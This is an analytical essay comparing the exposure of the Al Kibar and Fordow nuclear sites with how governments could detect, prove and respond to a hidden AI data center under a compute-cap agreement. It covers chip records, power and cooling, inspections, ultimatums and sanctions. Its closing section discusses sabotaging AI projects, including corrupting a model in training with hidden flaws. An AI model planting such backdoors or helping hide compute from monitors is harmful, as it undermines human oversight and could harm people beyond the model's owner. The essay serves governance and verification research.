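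Iran also had more ways to retaliate. Syria could have fired missiles at Israel, but Assad would have risked losing his army and his government. Iran had missiles too, and it could call on Hezbollah or try to close the Strait of Hormuz to oil tankers.

Waiting was also riskier at Al Kibar than at Fordow, because a running reactor becomes more dangerous to bomb every month and a centrifuge plant does not. The governments watching Fordow could therefore try inspection first and still bomb the plant later, while Israel believed it would lose the chance to bomb Al Kibar if it waited.

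Governments also choose which sites to bomb. Israel attacked Al Kibar partly because it expected to succeed, so its success is weak evidence about how attacks on harder targets would go. Similarly, if surgeons operate only on patients who are likely to survive, their survival rate is weak evidence about how the patients they turned away would have done.

### If the United States had exposed Al Kibar in May 2007

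By May 2007 the United States had known about the Israeli photographs for several weeks. If it had given the evidence to the IAEA in mid-May and demanded an inspection, then at the pace later achieved at Fordow, inspectors would have arrived around 20 June. They would have found a nearly complete reactor with no fuel in it, and Syria could not have passed it off as a missile building.

If Syria had let inspectors in, it would have had to declare the fuel as well as the reactor. The inspectors might then have counted the fuel rods in 2007 instead of 2026, though Syria could have hidden some. Syria could also have finished the reactor legally, since the NPT allows such reactors. Making 8 kilograms of plutonium would have taken almost a year at full power, and Syria would then have needed a plant to reprocess the fuel, so diplomats would have had at least a year to negotiate. But if the negotiations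 had failed, there would have been used fuel at Al Kibar when the civil war began.

Syria might well have refused, as it did when inspectors asked to return after June 2008. The comparison is imperfect because by then Syria had removed most of the evidence and had less to gain from cooperating.

Other governments would probably have been slow to respond to a refusal. In 2009 President Obama restrained American officials who wanted to press Syria harder in Vienna, because he hoped for better relations with Damascus, according to Hibbs. Yukiya Amano, who became head of the IAEA later that year, gave Syria more time to answer. In March 2011 several European allies of the United States still thought it was too early for a resolution. Governments would have felt more urgency about a reactor that was still standing, but Syria finished the external work in early August 2007, less than three months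 after the imagined disclosure.

If Al Kibar had been exposed in May 2007, Israel would probably still have attacked unless the United States had set a short deadline that Assad believed, since Olmert rejected diplomacy when Bush proposed it that July. After the exposure, Assad could not have claimed that Israel had hit an empty building, and Israel's plan for avoiding a war depended on leaving him that excuse. Outsiders would probably have learned more about the fuel, but at a higher risk of war.

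### If the United States or Israel had bombed Fordow in 2009

Inspectors found no centrifuges at Fordow in October 2009, so an attack that autumn would have hit pipes and empty halls. It might not have reached the halls, because Israel could not destroy them on its own even in June 2025, and the heavy bomb that the United States later used was still in development in 2009. An attacker could probably have blocked the entrances, but Iran could have dug them out or started again elsewhere.

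An attack on Fordow alone would also have left Natanz working. In 2009 Natanz was doing about 2,250 SWU a year, and Iran already had enough low-enriched uranium that it needed only about 1,450 SWU more for one bomb. If Iran had responded by expelling the inspectors, it could have done that enrichment at Natanz in about eight months, plus the time to rearrange the cascades.

The attacker would therefore have had to bomb much more than Fordow. *Before Attacking Iran, Israel Should Learn from Its 1981 Strike on Iraq* (2012), an essay from the Washington research institute CNAS, estimated that Israel would need dozens of aircraft and hundreds of guided bombs. The essay quotes General Martin Dempsey, then the highest-ranking American officer, as saying that an Israeli attack would set Iran back only "a couple of years". An American attack might have set Iran back further.

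Fordow opened in December 2011. A two-year delay would have moved the opening to the end of 2013, about when Iran accepted the interim deal. But after an attack there might have been no deal, and inspectors would probably have lost access to Natanz as well.

Exposure looks like a better choice than an early attack, which would have gained only a short delay. The argument for attacking early is reasonable, because in 2009 Iran had far fewer centrifuges than in 2025 and had not enriched any uranium above 5 percent, so it had less material to hide. But American intelligence agencies still believed that Iran had stopped its weapons program in 2003. The CNAS essay warned that bombing Iran in 2012 would settle the country's internal debate about nuclear weapons in favor of the hard-liners, and the same danger existed in 2009.

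### What earlier attacks achieved

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. Attacks were much more likely between states that had fought each other. The estimated effect was 2.845, almost three times its standard error of 1.006. Other researchers later got the same figure from the original data and code, which confirms the arithmetic but not the choice or classification of the cases.

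States were also more likely to attack when they expected the other side to use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter states from attacking. The attack on Al Kibar came after the period they studied and fits the pattern, since Israel had fought several wars with Syria. In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the press suggested, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought a direct war. That had changed by June 2025, as Israeli aircraft had struck targets in Iran in April and October 2024, according to the Washington Institute.

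The two researchers also studied 16 cases between 1942 and 2007 to see whether attacks work. Peacetime attacks delayed the target's program only modestly. Wartime attacks did worse, because bombs missed or the attackers did not know where the important sites were. Attacks achieved the most when they came long before the target was close to a nuclear weapon, which is also when they have the least support in international law.

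The finding on peacetime attacks rests on very little evidence. Fuhrmann and Kreps count only two peacetime strikes between 1941 and 2012, on Osirak and Al Kibar. Israel carried out both, and scholars disagree about whether the Osirak strike worked.

The wartime cases help explain why attacks fall short. Fuhrmann writes that Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on a heavy water plant in occupied Norway in November 1943 but set production back by only a few months. In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States bombed many Iraqi nuclear sites but left others untouched, partly because it did not know they existed.

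Governments have also planned attacks and then called them off. India considered bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, and the United States considered attacking China in the early 1960s and North Korea in 1994. Pakistan, China and North Korea all later tested nuclear weapons. An attack might have delayed or prevented those tests, or started a war, so these cases do not show which response works better either.

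### Did the attack on Osirak drive Iraq's program underground?

For years after Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak, many people assumed that it had kept Saddam Hussein from getting a bomb before the 1991 Gulf War. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005), argued that it had not delayed him much. His first reason was that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. Estimates of its possible output varied enormously:

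| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 8 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 8 years |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 4 years |
| France | 4 kg | 2 years |
| Israel | 8 kg | 1 year |
| Jeremy Tamsett, a defender of the raid | 25 kg | 4 months |

Iraq would also have had to deceive the inspectors and the French technicians at the reactor. Reiter reports that Iraq would have had to move highly radioactive rods about 1,200 times to make enough plutonium for one weapon. France supplied the fuel and could have stopped deliveries.

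His other reason was what Iraq did after the raid. Hussein released a leading physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from detention to work on the program, and moved the work out of the inspectors' sight. The program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. In 1990 Jafar expected Iraq to have enough enriched uranium for a bomb by 1993 or 1994.

Tamsett had argued the opposite a year before Reiter, pointing out that Iraq still had no bomb in 1991. He argued that the raid forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which proved much harder. Reiter replied that inspectors would have blocked the plutonium route anyway, and that Iraq had not yet solved several weapon design problems it would have faced with either material.

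Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources and found some truth on both sides. The raid started a secret weapons program, but it also forced Iraq onto a slower technical route. In a passage quoted by Carpenter and Grufman, she still thought the most important result was that Iraq tried harder to get a bomb.

Braut-Hegghammer's claim that no weapons program existed before the raid conflicts with Reiter, who repeats an account that in December 1979 Hussein ordered his scientists to build a bomb. That account comes from the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist whose reliability others have challenged. Her interviews with several scientists seem to be better evidence. An excerpt from the Arms Control Association quotes her describing the program before the raid as "both directionless and disorganized".

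Iraq was also at war with Iran from 1980 to 1988, which gave Hussein another reason to want a bomb, so the raid cannot explain all of the program's growth. But Jafar's release that September and Hussein's instructions to him are good evidence that the raid contributed.

Reiter's main objections to the Osirak raid do not apply to Al Kibar. The Syrian reactor was well suited to making plutonium, and no inspectors or foreign suppliers are known to have been able to stop its misuse. Iraq expanded its nuclear program after the Osirak raid, but inspectors have reported no sign that Syria did the same after 2007.

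The Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, by Braut-Hegghammer, offers a possible explanation. A state at an early stage may decide that rebuilding costs too much. A state partway to producing its own bomb material might give up or try harder. A state that can already produce it, as Iran could, may speed up. This pattern fits Syria and Iraq, but Braut-Hegghammer presents it only as a plausible hypothesis. Syria's civil war began less than four years after the strike and might have kept Assad from rebuilding even if the strike alone would not have.

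### What other states may have learned

After 1981, Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis to disperse and disguise their factories, according to Reiter. *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*, a thesis, concluded that the raid gave Israel a one-time benefit, because later targets would be better protected and harder to find.

Fordow supports that view, but the strike on Al Kibar cannot have inspired the site, because Iran designed its tunnels several years earlier. Iran may have learned from Osirak, or from its own experience in the 1980s, when Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished power plant at Bushehr.

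Other governments might also conclude that a secret plant is worth building even if it is exposed, since Iran kept its tunnels and some of its centrifuges under the 2015 deal. The 2025 bombing makes building one less attractive, but it also gives states less reason to admit inspectors. There is little direct evidence of what other governments have concluded from either case.

### What the 2025 bombing of Fordow can show so far

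The June 2025 bombing of Fordow allows a better comparison in one respect, because other governments had already tried inspection and negotiation at the same plant. The bombing showed that the United States could badly damage a plant deep inside a mountain. Fordow is not known to have enriched any uranium since. By November 2026 the stoppage had lasted 17 months, compared with three years and ten months under the 2015 deal. To match that, the current stoppage would have to last until April 2029.

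Outsiders know much less about Iran's nuclear program now than they did before the attack, when inspectors could count the centrifuges at Fordow and verify the stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent. In November 2026 the IAEA said it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared nuclear material in peaceful use, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. This does not mean that Iran has diverted any of that material.

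The loss matters because turning 60 percent enriched uranium into enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb takes only about 60 separative work units (SWU). A single cascade of about 170 of Iran's newer IR-6 centrifuges could do that in roughly a month. To do it in secret, Iran would need the uranium and a working cascade in a place nobody was watching, and no public evidence shows that it has both.

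Braut-Hegghammer's hypothesis implies that Iran may now try harder to build a bomb. The IAEA has seen no attempt to rebuild the damaged plants, which is slight evidence against the hypothesis, but Iran would have good reason to do such work elsewhere. The bombing was also part of a larger attack, and a second war followed in February 2026, so it will be hard to say which of these events caused whatever Iran does next.

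## How would a hidden data center be found and a violation proved?

Analysts could not explain the sites at Al Kibar and Fordow until they had other evidence. A hidden data center would probably be found in the same way. Nobody has yet searched for one under an agreement, so estimates of what would work come from studies of ordinary data centers and from draft agreements.

One such draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI more capable than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and any cluster outside a monitored facility with more computing power than 16 H100s. The H100 is an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia, and researchers use it as a unit for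 comparing sites that contain different chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

### Records of who bought the chips

Investigators can look for the chips before they look for a building. Manufacturers know whom they sold to, and customs and bank records show deliveries and payments. If a country has bought many more chips than it has declared, some are unaccounted for, though the records may not show where they are.

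*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. Epoch had traced 15.7 million chips, or 78 percent, to the companies that own them, but the data centers it had located held only about 3 million, or 15 percent. Governments could probably locate many more, because Epoch looked only for large sites it could confirm from public sources. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, those sources include land-use maps and permits for gas turbines, which a secret state project would be unlikely to publish.

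Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators to trace much of the remainder too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for, enough for ten clusters of 100,000. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by 2025, so a gap of this size is realistic.

Purchases played a minor part in exposing the two nuclear sites. Syria's barite had an innocent explanation, and Iran made its own centrifuges, so no foreign seller had a record of them. AI chips are easier to follow because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore recommends tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret buildings.

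Their advice works best for chips that nobody has made yet. Older chips may have been resold several times. If a country made chips in factories closed to inspectors, other governments would face the problem the IAEA has had in Iran since 2022, when it lost count of the centrifuges Iran was making.

### Power and cooling

An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw up to about 70 megawatts. Other server parts and the network bring the total to about 150 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026). Studies of smaller sites assume 1 to 1.2 kilowatts per chip. Given these estimates, a site with 10,000 chips would need 10 to 15 megawatts.

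A supply of that size usually requires a substation and power lines that satellites can see. The local utility's records would also show a load that hardly changes between day and night. But other data centers and cryptocurrency mines use power in the same way. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, which probably missed some in China and some owned by private companies. The number must have grown since. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites, some drawing as much as 500 megawatts.

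Almost all of this electricity turns into heat. Al Kibar would have had to get rid of 25 megawatts of heat, about as much as 17,000 to 25,000 H100s produce with their supporting equipment. The Syrians could use the Euphrates for cooling, but most data centers release their heat into the air through equipment on the roof or beside the building.

How much this equipment stands out depends on the size of the site:

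| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What an outsider might see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building of this size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning |

The researcher Joshua Clymer tested a computer program that recognizes data centers in satellite images. The program found every data center above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four smaller ones. This was a single small test, and the owners of those sites were not trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state tried to hide a data center, outsiders could not rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding one near the top of that range would be difficult.

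The sites that matter are also likely to get smaller. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls about threefold each year, and that the work chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. If both trends continued for two years, a training run that now needs a 10-megawatt site would need less than half a megawatt. Developers may also learn to spread one run over many sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 20 sites with 5,000 chips each, drawing about 6 megawatts per site, instead of one site with 100,000 chips.

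### Construction seen from above

Satellites are better at following a known construction site than at finding an unknown one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares company announcements with images of a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. On 21 April 2025 the company said the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations. The steel frame was still going up in August.

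The study also covers Colossus, a data center in Memphis owned by the AI company xAI. Epoch used the visible cooling equipment to estimate that Colossus needed between 200 and 500 megawatts, which fits its published capacity of 300. In April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at the site, although xAI had been offered permits for only 15. The violation was easy to prove because the permitted number was public and anyone could count the turbines.

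Satellite photographs cannot show the chips, or whether anyone is using them. Photographs taken before the roof goes on may show where the rows of servers will stand. Later photographs show less until workers install the substations and cooling equipment, shortly before the site opens. Analysts had the same difficulty with the finished shell at Al Kibar and the tunnels at Fordow.

A data center could also be built underground or on the seabed. Teague and colleagues found that an undersea site with 100,000 H100s is technically possible but much harder to run than one on land. Satellites would probably not detect the heat of a working site except in shallow, calm water. A passive listening device would have to be within roughly 5 to 20 kilometers to pick up the hum of its electrical equipment, which usually means inside the country's territorial waters, and a wind farm or a ship could produce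 a similar hum.

Building an undersea data center would be harder to hide. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 can handle the power cables such a site needs. Repairs would also keep bringing ships back. Teague and colleagues therefore think a state would be more likely to choose an underground site or an ordinary industrial building.

### People who know about the site

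A large data center needs many people to build and maintain it. When Meta trained one of its models on 16,384 H100s, equipment failures and other problems interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Technicians have to replace failed parts, and any of them might talk to a foreign intelligence service.

Human sources can reveal a site too small for a satellite to distinguish, though a small site also has fewer people who could expose it. Spreading the chips across many sites makes each site less visible but requires more visits. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* considers a secret network of tens of thousands of sites and argues that its organizers could never be sure every technician would keep quiet.

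An agreement could encourage people to report violations. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) points to an American program that pays people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. Money and legal protection would do less to encourage someone inside a state that executes spies, as Iran executed Alireza Akbari.

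Stolen photographs confirmed that Al Kibar was a nuclear reactor, and a human source probably helped to identify Fordow. But another human source, Curveball, misled the United States about Iraq with invented claims, so a technician's report of a hidden data center would need support from records or images before other governments relied on it.

| Sign | Best use against a hidden data center | Role at Al Kibar | Role at Fordow |
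|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | Showing that chips are missing | Minor and ambiguous | Analysts watched for deliveries of pipes and vacuum equipment |
| Power supply | Sites of about 10 MW or more | Hidden underground | Little to see |
| Cooling | Sites of about 10 MW or more | Supported the case, but appeared late | No known role |
| Construction | Following a suspected site over time | Most of it finished before analysts noticed the site | Raised suspicion years before there was proof |
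| Human sources and stolen files | Locating a site or showing its interior | Decisive | Probably important |

### Three separate claims

Analysts were much more confident that the building at Al Kibar was a reactor than that it was part of a weapons program. A government that suspected a hidden data center would also have to prove several claims, and evidence for one would not necessarily support the others.

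| Claim | Evidence that could support it | Main source of doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The building is a data center | Satellite images, power use, cooling equipment, a visit | Other industries use similar power and cooling |
| It holds undeclared AI chips above the limit | Sales records, photographs of the interior, an inspectors' count | Many data centers have few or no AI chips, and chips can be moved |
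| A forbidden training run has taken place there | Training logs, saved copies of the model, testimony from staff | The same chips do lawful work |

Outside evidence could make the first claim very likely, and a visit would settle it. Scher and colleagues point out that racks of servers and their cooling equipment are unmistakable from inside. Inspectors might therefore visit a suspicious aluminum smelter, which uses about as much power as a large data center, to confirm that it is a smelter.

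The second claim depends partly on where the agreement sets its limit. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would cap processing speed, one at 10¹⁹ operations a second and the other at 10²⁰. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵, so these caps correspond to roughly 10,000 and 100,000 chips. Suppose analysts estimate from the cooling equipment that a site has between 8,000 and 20,000 chips. That would be far above a limit of 16 chips, so they would not need an exact count. Under a cap of 10,000 chips, the same estimate would not show whether the owner had broken the rule.

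Analysts would still have to show that the building contained AI chips and not the ordinary processors that run websites and company databases. Photographs of the interior could show this if analysts matched them with features visible from outside, as the CIA did for Al Kibar. Sales records could link the site to a known delivery.

An inspection would give better evidence. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests adapting two methods from nuclear inspection: checking a building against its design information, and searching for items its owner has not declared. The first would help reveal rooms missing from the plans. Inspectors counting chips would have to guard against someone moving them between rooms during the visit. They would then compare their count with the country's declaration.

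### Why a training run is hardest to prove

An agreement would probably allow companies to run existing models, which they do on the same chips they use to train new ones. From outside, a data center serving millions of users can look much like one carrying out a forbidden training run. Scher and Thiergart think that even at a known site, it would be difficult to tell the two apart by their power use if the owner were trying to deceive inspectors.

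Inspectors would have better methods at declared sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between them, and sensors that measure their power use. Inspectors could then repeat part of the declared work on a computer both sides trust and check that the result matched. Many of these tools do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested. They would also have to be in place while the chips were working, and a hidden site would have none of them.

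A training run can also be very short. At full speed, 10,000 H100s would reach Scher and colleagues' limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 1.2 days. Chips rarely run at full speed, but even at 40 percent the run would take only three days. Inspectors entered Fordow five weeks after Iran's first letter about it, which was fast by the IAEA's standards. In that time, the same chips could complete about twelve such runs at 40 percent speed.

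Electricity records would help only a little, because they could show that a site had used enough electricity for a forbidden run but not that it had used the electricity for that purpose. If the chips ran at 40 percent of full speed and drew 1.2 kilowatts each, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would use about 840 megawatt-hours, roughly as much as 90 American homes use in a year.

Uranium leaves evidence that is very hard to remove. Syria demolished and buried its reactor, but inspectors still found uranium particles there nine months after the strike. Computation leaves nothing comparable in the building. A chip's working memory loses its contents when the power goes off, and the owner can erase or remove the disks that hold the code, the logs and the trained model. An inspector who samples the chips afterwards will not learn what they calculated.

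Some evidence might survive elsewhere. An employee might keep a copy of the logs, or an intelligence service might have intercepted messages about the project. The model might also turn up, and its abilities might suggest that somebody had trained it with more computing than the agreement allowed. That would be weak evidence if better methods could produce the same abilities with less computing, and it would not show where the training happened. Stolen logs would be stronger evidence, but they are easier to forge than a building, so other governments would want to compare them with power records and testimony.

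### Making the undeclared site the violation

An agreement can avoid much of this difficulty by banning undeclared sites themselves. Scher and colleagues' draft bans unmonitored clusters of more than 16 H100s, so an inspector who found 1,000 in an unmonitored warehouse would not have to prove how they had been used. The ban also guards against secret training runs, because a cluster of 16 would need two years at full speed to reach the draft's limit on training.

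The draft treats intent similarly. If someone develops AI without authorization and beyond the agreed limits, the parties must assume that the aim was superintelligence. They could then declare a breach without having to prove intent, which was the hardest question about Al Kibar.

The IAEA used the same approach at Fordow, where it had to show only that Iran had reported the plant late, not that Iran meant to make bomb fuel there. The Board likewise based its finding against Syria on the country's failure to declare the reactor.

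Fordow also shows how a reporting rule can fail. Iran claimed to have suspended the stricter rule, and outsiders could not see when it decided to build. An AI agreement would be easier to enforce if the duty to report began with a visible event, such as delivery of the chips, and if no party could suspend that duty alone. The agreement would also need a clear definition of an AI chip, which Scher and colleagues leave to a later annex.

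Honest mistakes would be common at first, so the draft gives countries more time to register smaller clusters. They would have to register clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more by the first day, but would have ten days for clusters of 1,000, a hundred days for 100, and into the second year for 16. In the first weeks, an unregistered site with 10,000 chips would count as a violation, but a small university cluster that someone forgot to register would not.

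This approach still depends on inspectors getting access. Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal to admit them as a breach in itself, and note that other parties might also presume the state was hiding something worse. Syria's refusals after 2008 delayed the IAEA's finding by years, and under such a rule Syria would have faced consequences for them sooner. But in Scher and colleagues' draft, a council made up at first of the United States and China must approve these inspections, and the article that sets up the council requires it to decide by consensus. Read on its own, that article would let either country block an inspection of its own territory.

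Proving that a site was undeclared would show that a state had broken the agreement, but governments would still not know how much danger they faced. The state might already have trained a powerful model and copied it somewhere else.

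## Which responses would fit a hidden data center?

A government that found a hidden data center would probably have less time to act than Israel had in Syria. The best response is a demand that the owner switch off the chips and admit inspectors within days, backed by penalties that the parties agreed on beforehand. An attack could do little good once the site had trained a dangerous model, and against a nuclear-armed state it could start a far worse war than the one Israel risked in 2007.

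### How much time there would be

The length of a training run depends on its size and on the speed of the chips:

training time = FLOP needed ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × share of full speed)

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second at full speed, and 40 percent of that is realistic for a large run. At that rate, 100,000 H100s would perform 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a second and reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days.

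| Size of the run | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 9.5 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 8 years | 9.5 months | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 79 years | 8 years | 9.5 months |

Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals to ban training runs above a certain size. One sets the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. Governments might set their limit anywhere in this range.

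Israel bombed Al Kibar six months after the Mossad copied the photographs. In that time, 100,000 H100s could complete six runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each. The allies announced Fordow about eight months after they became confident of its purpose, and they had been watching the mountain since at least 2006.

The same hidden site would need more than nine months to exceed a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, which would leave time for diplomacy. That margin would shrink if training methods kept improving. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would take about a ninth as much in two years, and 100,000 H100s could train it in a month.

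The whole project would take longer than these figures suggest. Developers run experiments first, some runs fail, and the model needs further training and testing after the main run. A government that found the site before the chips arrived might have as much time as Israel did, but it would have more trouble telling how much was left. At Al Kibar, the unfinished pump house showed that the reactor could not start yet. The owner of a working data center can begin a forbidden run without changing anything an outsider can see.

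A state would also have to choose between speed and secrecy. A site with 100,000 H100s needs about 150 megawatts, so other governments would have a good chance of noticing it. A site with 10,000 is easier to hide but would take nine and a half months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

### What an attack would leave behind

Israel destroyed the reactor at Al Kibar before it had made any plutonium. A strike on a data center might not destroy what it has produced, because the product is a file that its owner can copy. A model with a trillion weights, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight. That fits on a pocket-sized drive, and a 10-gigabit connection could send it to another country in about half an hour. Developers also save copies of unfinished models so that they can resume after a failure, so an attack during a training run might destroy only the work done since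 the last copy.

Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. At one byte per weight, the same model needs 1 terabyte of memory. The largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, 16 H100s, has about 1.3 terabytes, so it could run one copy. It could do only a little work at a time, so destroying the data center would still limit what its owner could do with the model. Scher and colleagues accept that once someone has trained an AI that is dangerous to run, governments would need more invasive measures to control the running of models as well as their training.

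Chips are harder to move than files. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so 100,000 chips weigh roughly 1,600 tonnes with their servers, or at least 80 truckloads. Satellites might detect the trucks, and the chips would be useless until they reached another building with enough power and cooling. The owner would need fewer than ten trucks to move 10,000 chips.

| | Reactor (Al Kibar) | Enrichment plant (Fordow) | Hidden data center (100,000 H100s) |
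|---|---|---|---|
| Time to danger | Almost a year at full power for 8 kg of plutonium, then reprocessing | In 2009, at least six months for one bomb's worth; by 2025, a few days | Three days for 10²⁵ FLOP, a month for 10²⁶ |
| Ease of rebuilding | Hard without foreign help | Easier, because Iran made its own centrifuges | A new building is easy; new chips are hard to get if sellers refuse |
| Harm from attack | Deaths at the site; radioactive release if the reactor has run | Deaths at the site; toxic uranium gas | Deaths at the site; loss of any lawful services it ran |
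| What survives destruction | Fuel stored elsewhere, trained staff | Enriched uranium, spare centrifuges, trained staff | Copies of the model, code, trained staff, some chips |
| Proof | Photographs, the building's remains, uranium particles | Inspectors' counts and samples | A count of the chips; little or no trace of what they computed |

A hidden data center leaves other countries less time to respond than the reactor at Al Kibar did, or than Fordow did in 2009, though by 2025 Fordow could also have produced material for a bomb within days. More could survive an attack on the data center than on either nuclear site, because its owner can keep copies of a model elsewhere, while uranium can't be copied. But the data center would be harder to rebuild, provided that other countries control the supply of chips.

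### A private demand and an inspection

The private ultimatum that President Bush considered in 2007 would have given Assad time to prepare, but Assad could not have moved the reactor. The owner of a data center could use a similar warning to send a model abroad and erase the records.

A private demand still makes sense as a first step, because many suspicions would be wrong. The building might be a cryptocurrency mine, or a company might have failed to register its chips. The owner would lose a few days of computing over a mistaken demand, whereas bombing the wrong building would kill people.

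The demand should therefore be for something quick that outsiders can check. Switching off the chips would stop any training run at once, and the owner could do it from a single point. Infrared satellite images or electricity records might confirm that a large site had powered down. Neither nuclear case offered a first step this easy to take and reverse. Syria could have stopped building, but it would still have had a reactor weeks or months from starting.

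Inspectors would then have to arrive within days. The five weeks it took to get into Fordow would be long enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP if the chips stayed on. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* finds no known major failure by the strongest nuclear inspection systems, while an older system, designed mainly for declared sites, repeatedly missed secret ones. In those cases, other governments discovered the weapons programs, or the states abandoned them, before anyone had a bomb. Making bomb material takes so long that even late discovery came in time.

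Inspection would also need to lead to action at the site. At Fordow, inspectors reported each increase in enrichment but could not stop it. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that once governments find a hidden site, they will either monitor it or dismantle it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) compares dismantling data centers to the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, under which countries destroyed some of their warships.

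It would be cheaper to move the chips to a monitored data center. Iran did something similar in 2016, when it put most of Fordow's centrifuges into storage under IAEA seal. The chips' owner could keep earning money from them at the new site, which might make the terms easier to accept. But even after counting every chip, an inspector cannot confirm that no copy of a model has left the building.

### Public exposure, sanctions and chip denial

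Exposing Fordow helped win Russian and Chinese votes at the IAEA and made it hard for Iran to keep inspectors out. Exposing a data center could work the same way, but it might also cause an agreement to cap compute to collapse. When Iran's plant became public, no other government could respond by making a bomb the following month. Parties to a compute cap would have large data centers of their own, and some might resume training as soon as they believed a rival was cheating. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may one day have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

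An accuser would therefore do better to go public after the chips were off or the owner had refused to switch them off. It could then report both the violation and what had happened to the site, and other parties would have less reason to panic.

Sanctions would probably come too late to stop a training run. The first UN sanctions on Iran took ten months. Later, harsher sanctions did not keep Iran from filling Fordow with centrifuges, though they probably helped bring about the 2015 deal.

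Denying chips would hinder a data center more than sanctions hindered Fordow, because Iran could make its own centrifuges, but few countries can make advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only three companies make the fast memory these chips use, and that the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. If these firms and TSMC stopped supplying a country, it could hardly expand a hidden site or replace one it had lost.

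Denying new chips to a hidden data center would not stop a training run that had started, because the chips it already had would keep working. Even if every interruption in Meta's 54-day training run had destroyed a chip, at that rate the cluster would have lost only about 17 percent of its chips in a year. Chip denial works well when used before a violation or combined with a shutdown.

### Sabotage and attack

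Sabotage could slow a data center without an open attack. A foreign government might break into the computers, cut the power, or corrupt the model during training. If nobody claimed responsibility, the target's leaders would have less reason to retaliate, just as Assad had less reason to when Israel stayed silent about bombing Al Kibar.

The nuclear record suggests that sabotage delays a project without ending it. Iran said explosives had cut the power lines to Fordow in August 2012, but it continued to install centrifuges there. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique of plans to deter AI projects by threatening to sabotage them, adds the example of Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges. The attack succeeded, but it probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. An AI developer who noticed a similar attack could turn off the power before it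 spread, or restart training from a saved copy. In war games that the paper's author took part in, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but the attacks never stopped development.

Corrupting the model might have a more lasting effect. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a saboteur could insert hidden flaws into a model, or merely claim to have done so, and its owner might then not trust it for military work. Few other responses could affect every copy of the model. But corrupting it is also risky, because a powerful model with hidden flaws might harm people other than its owner.

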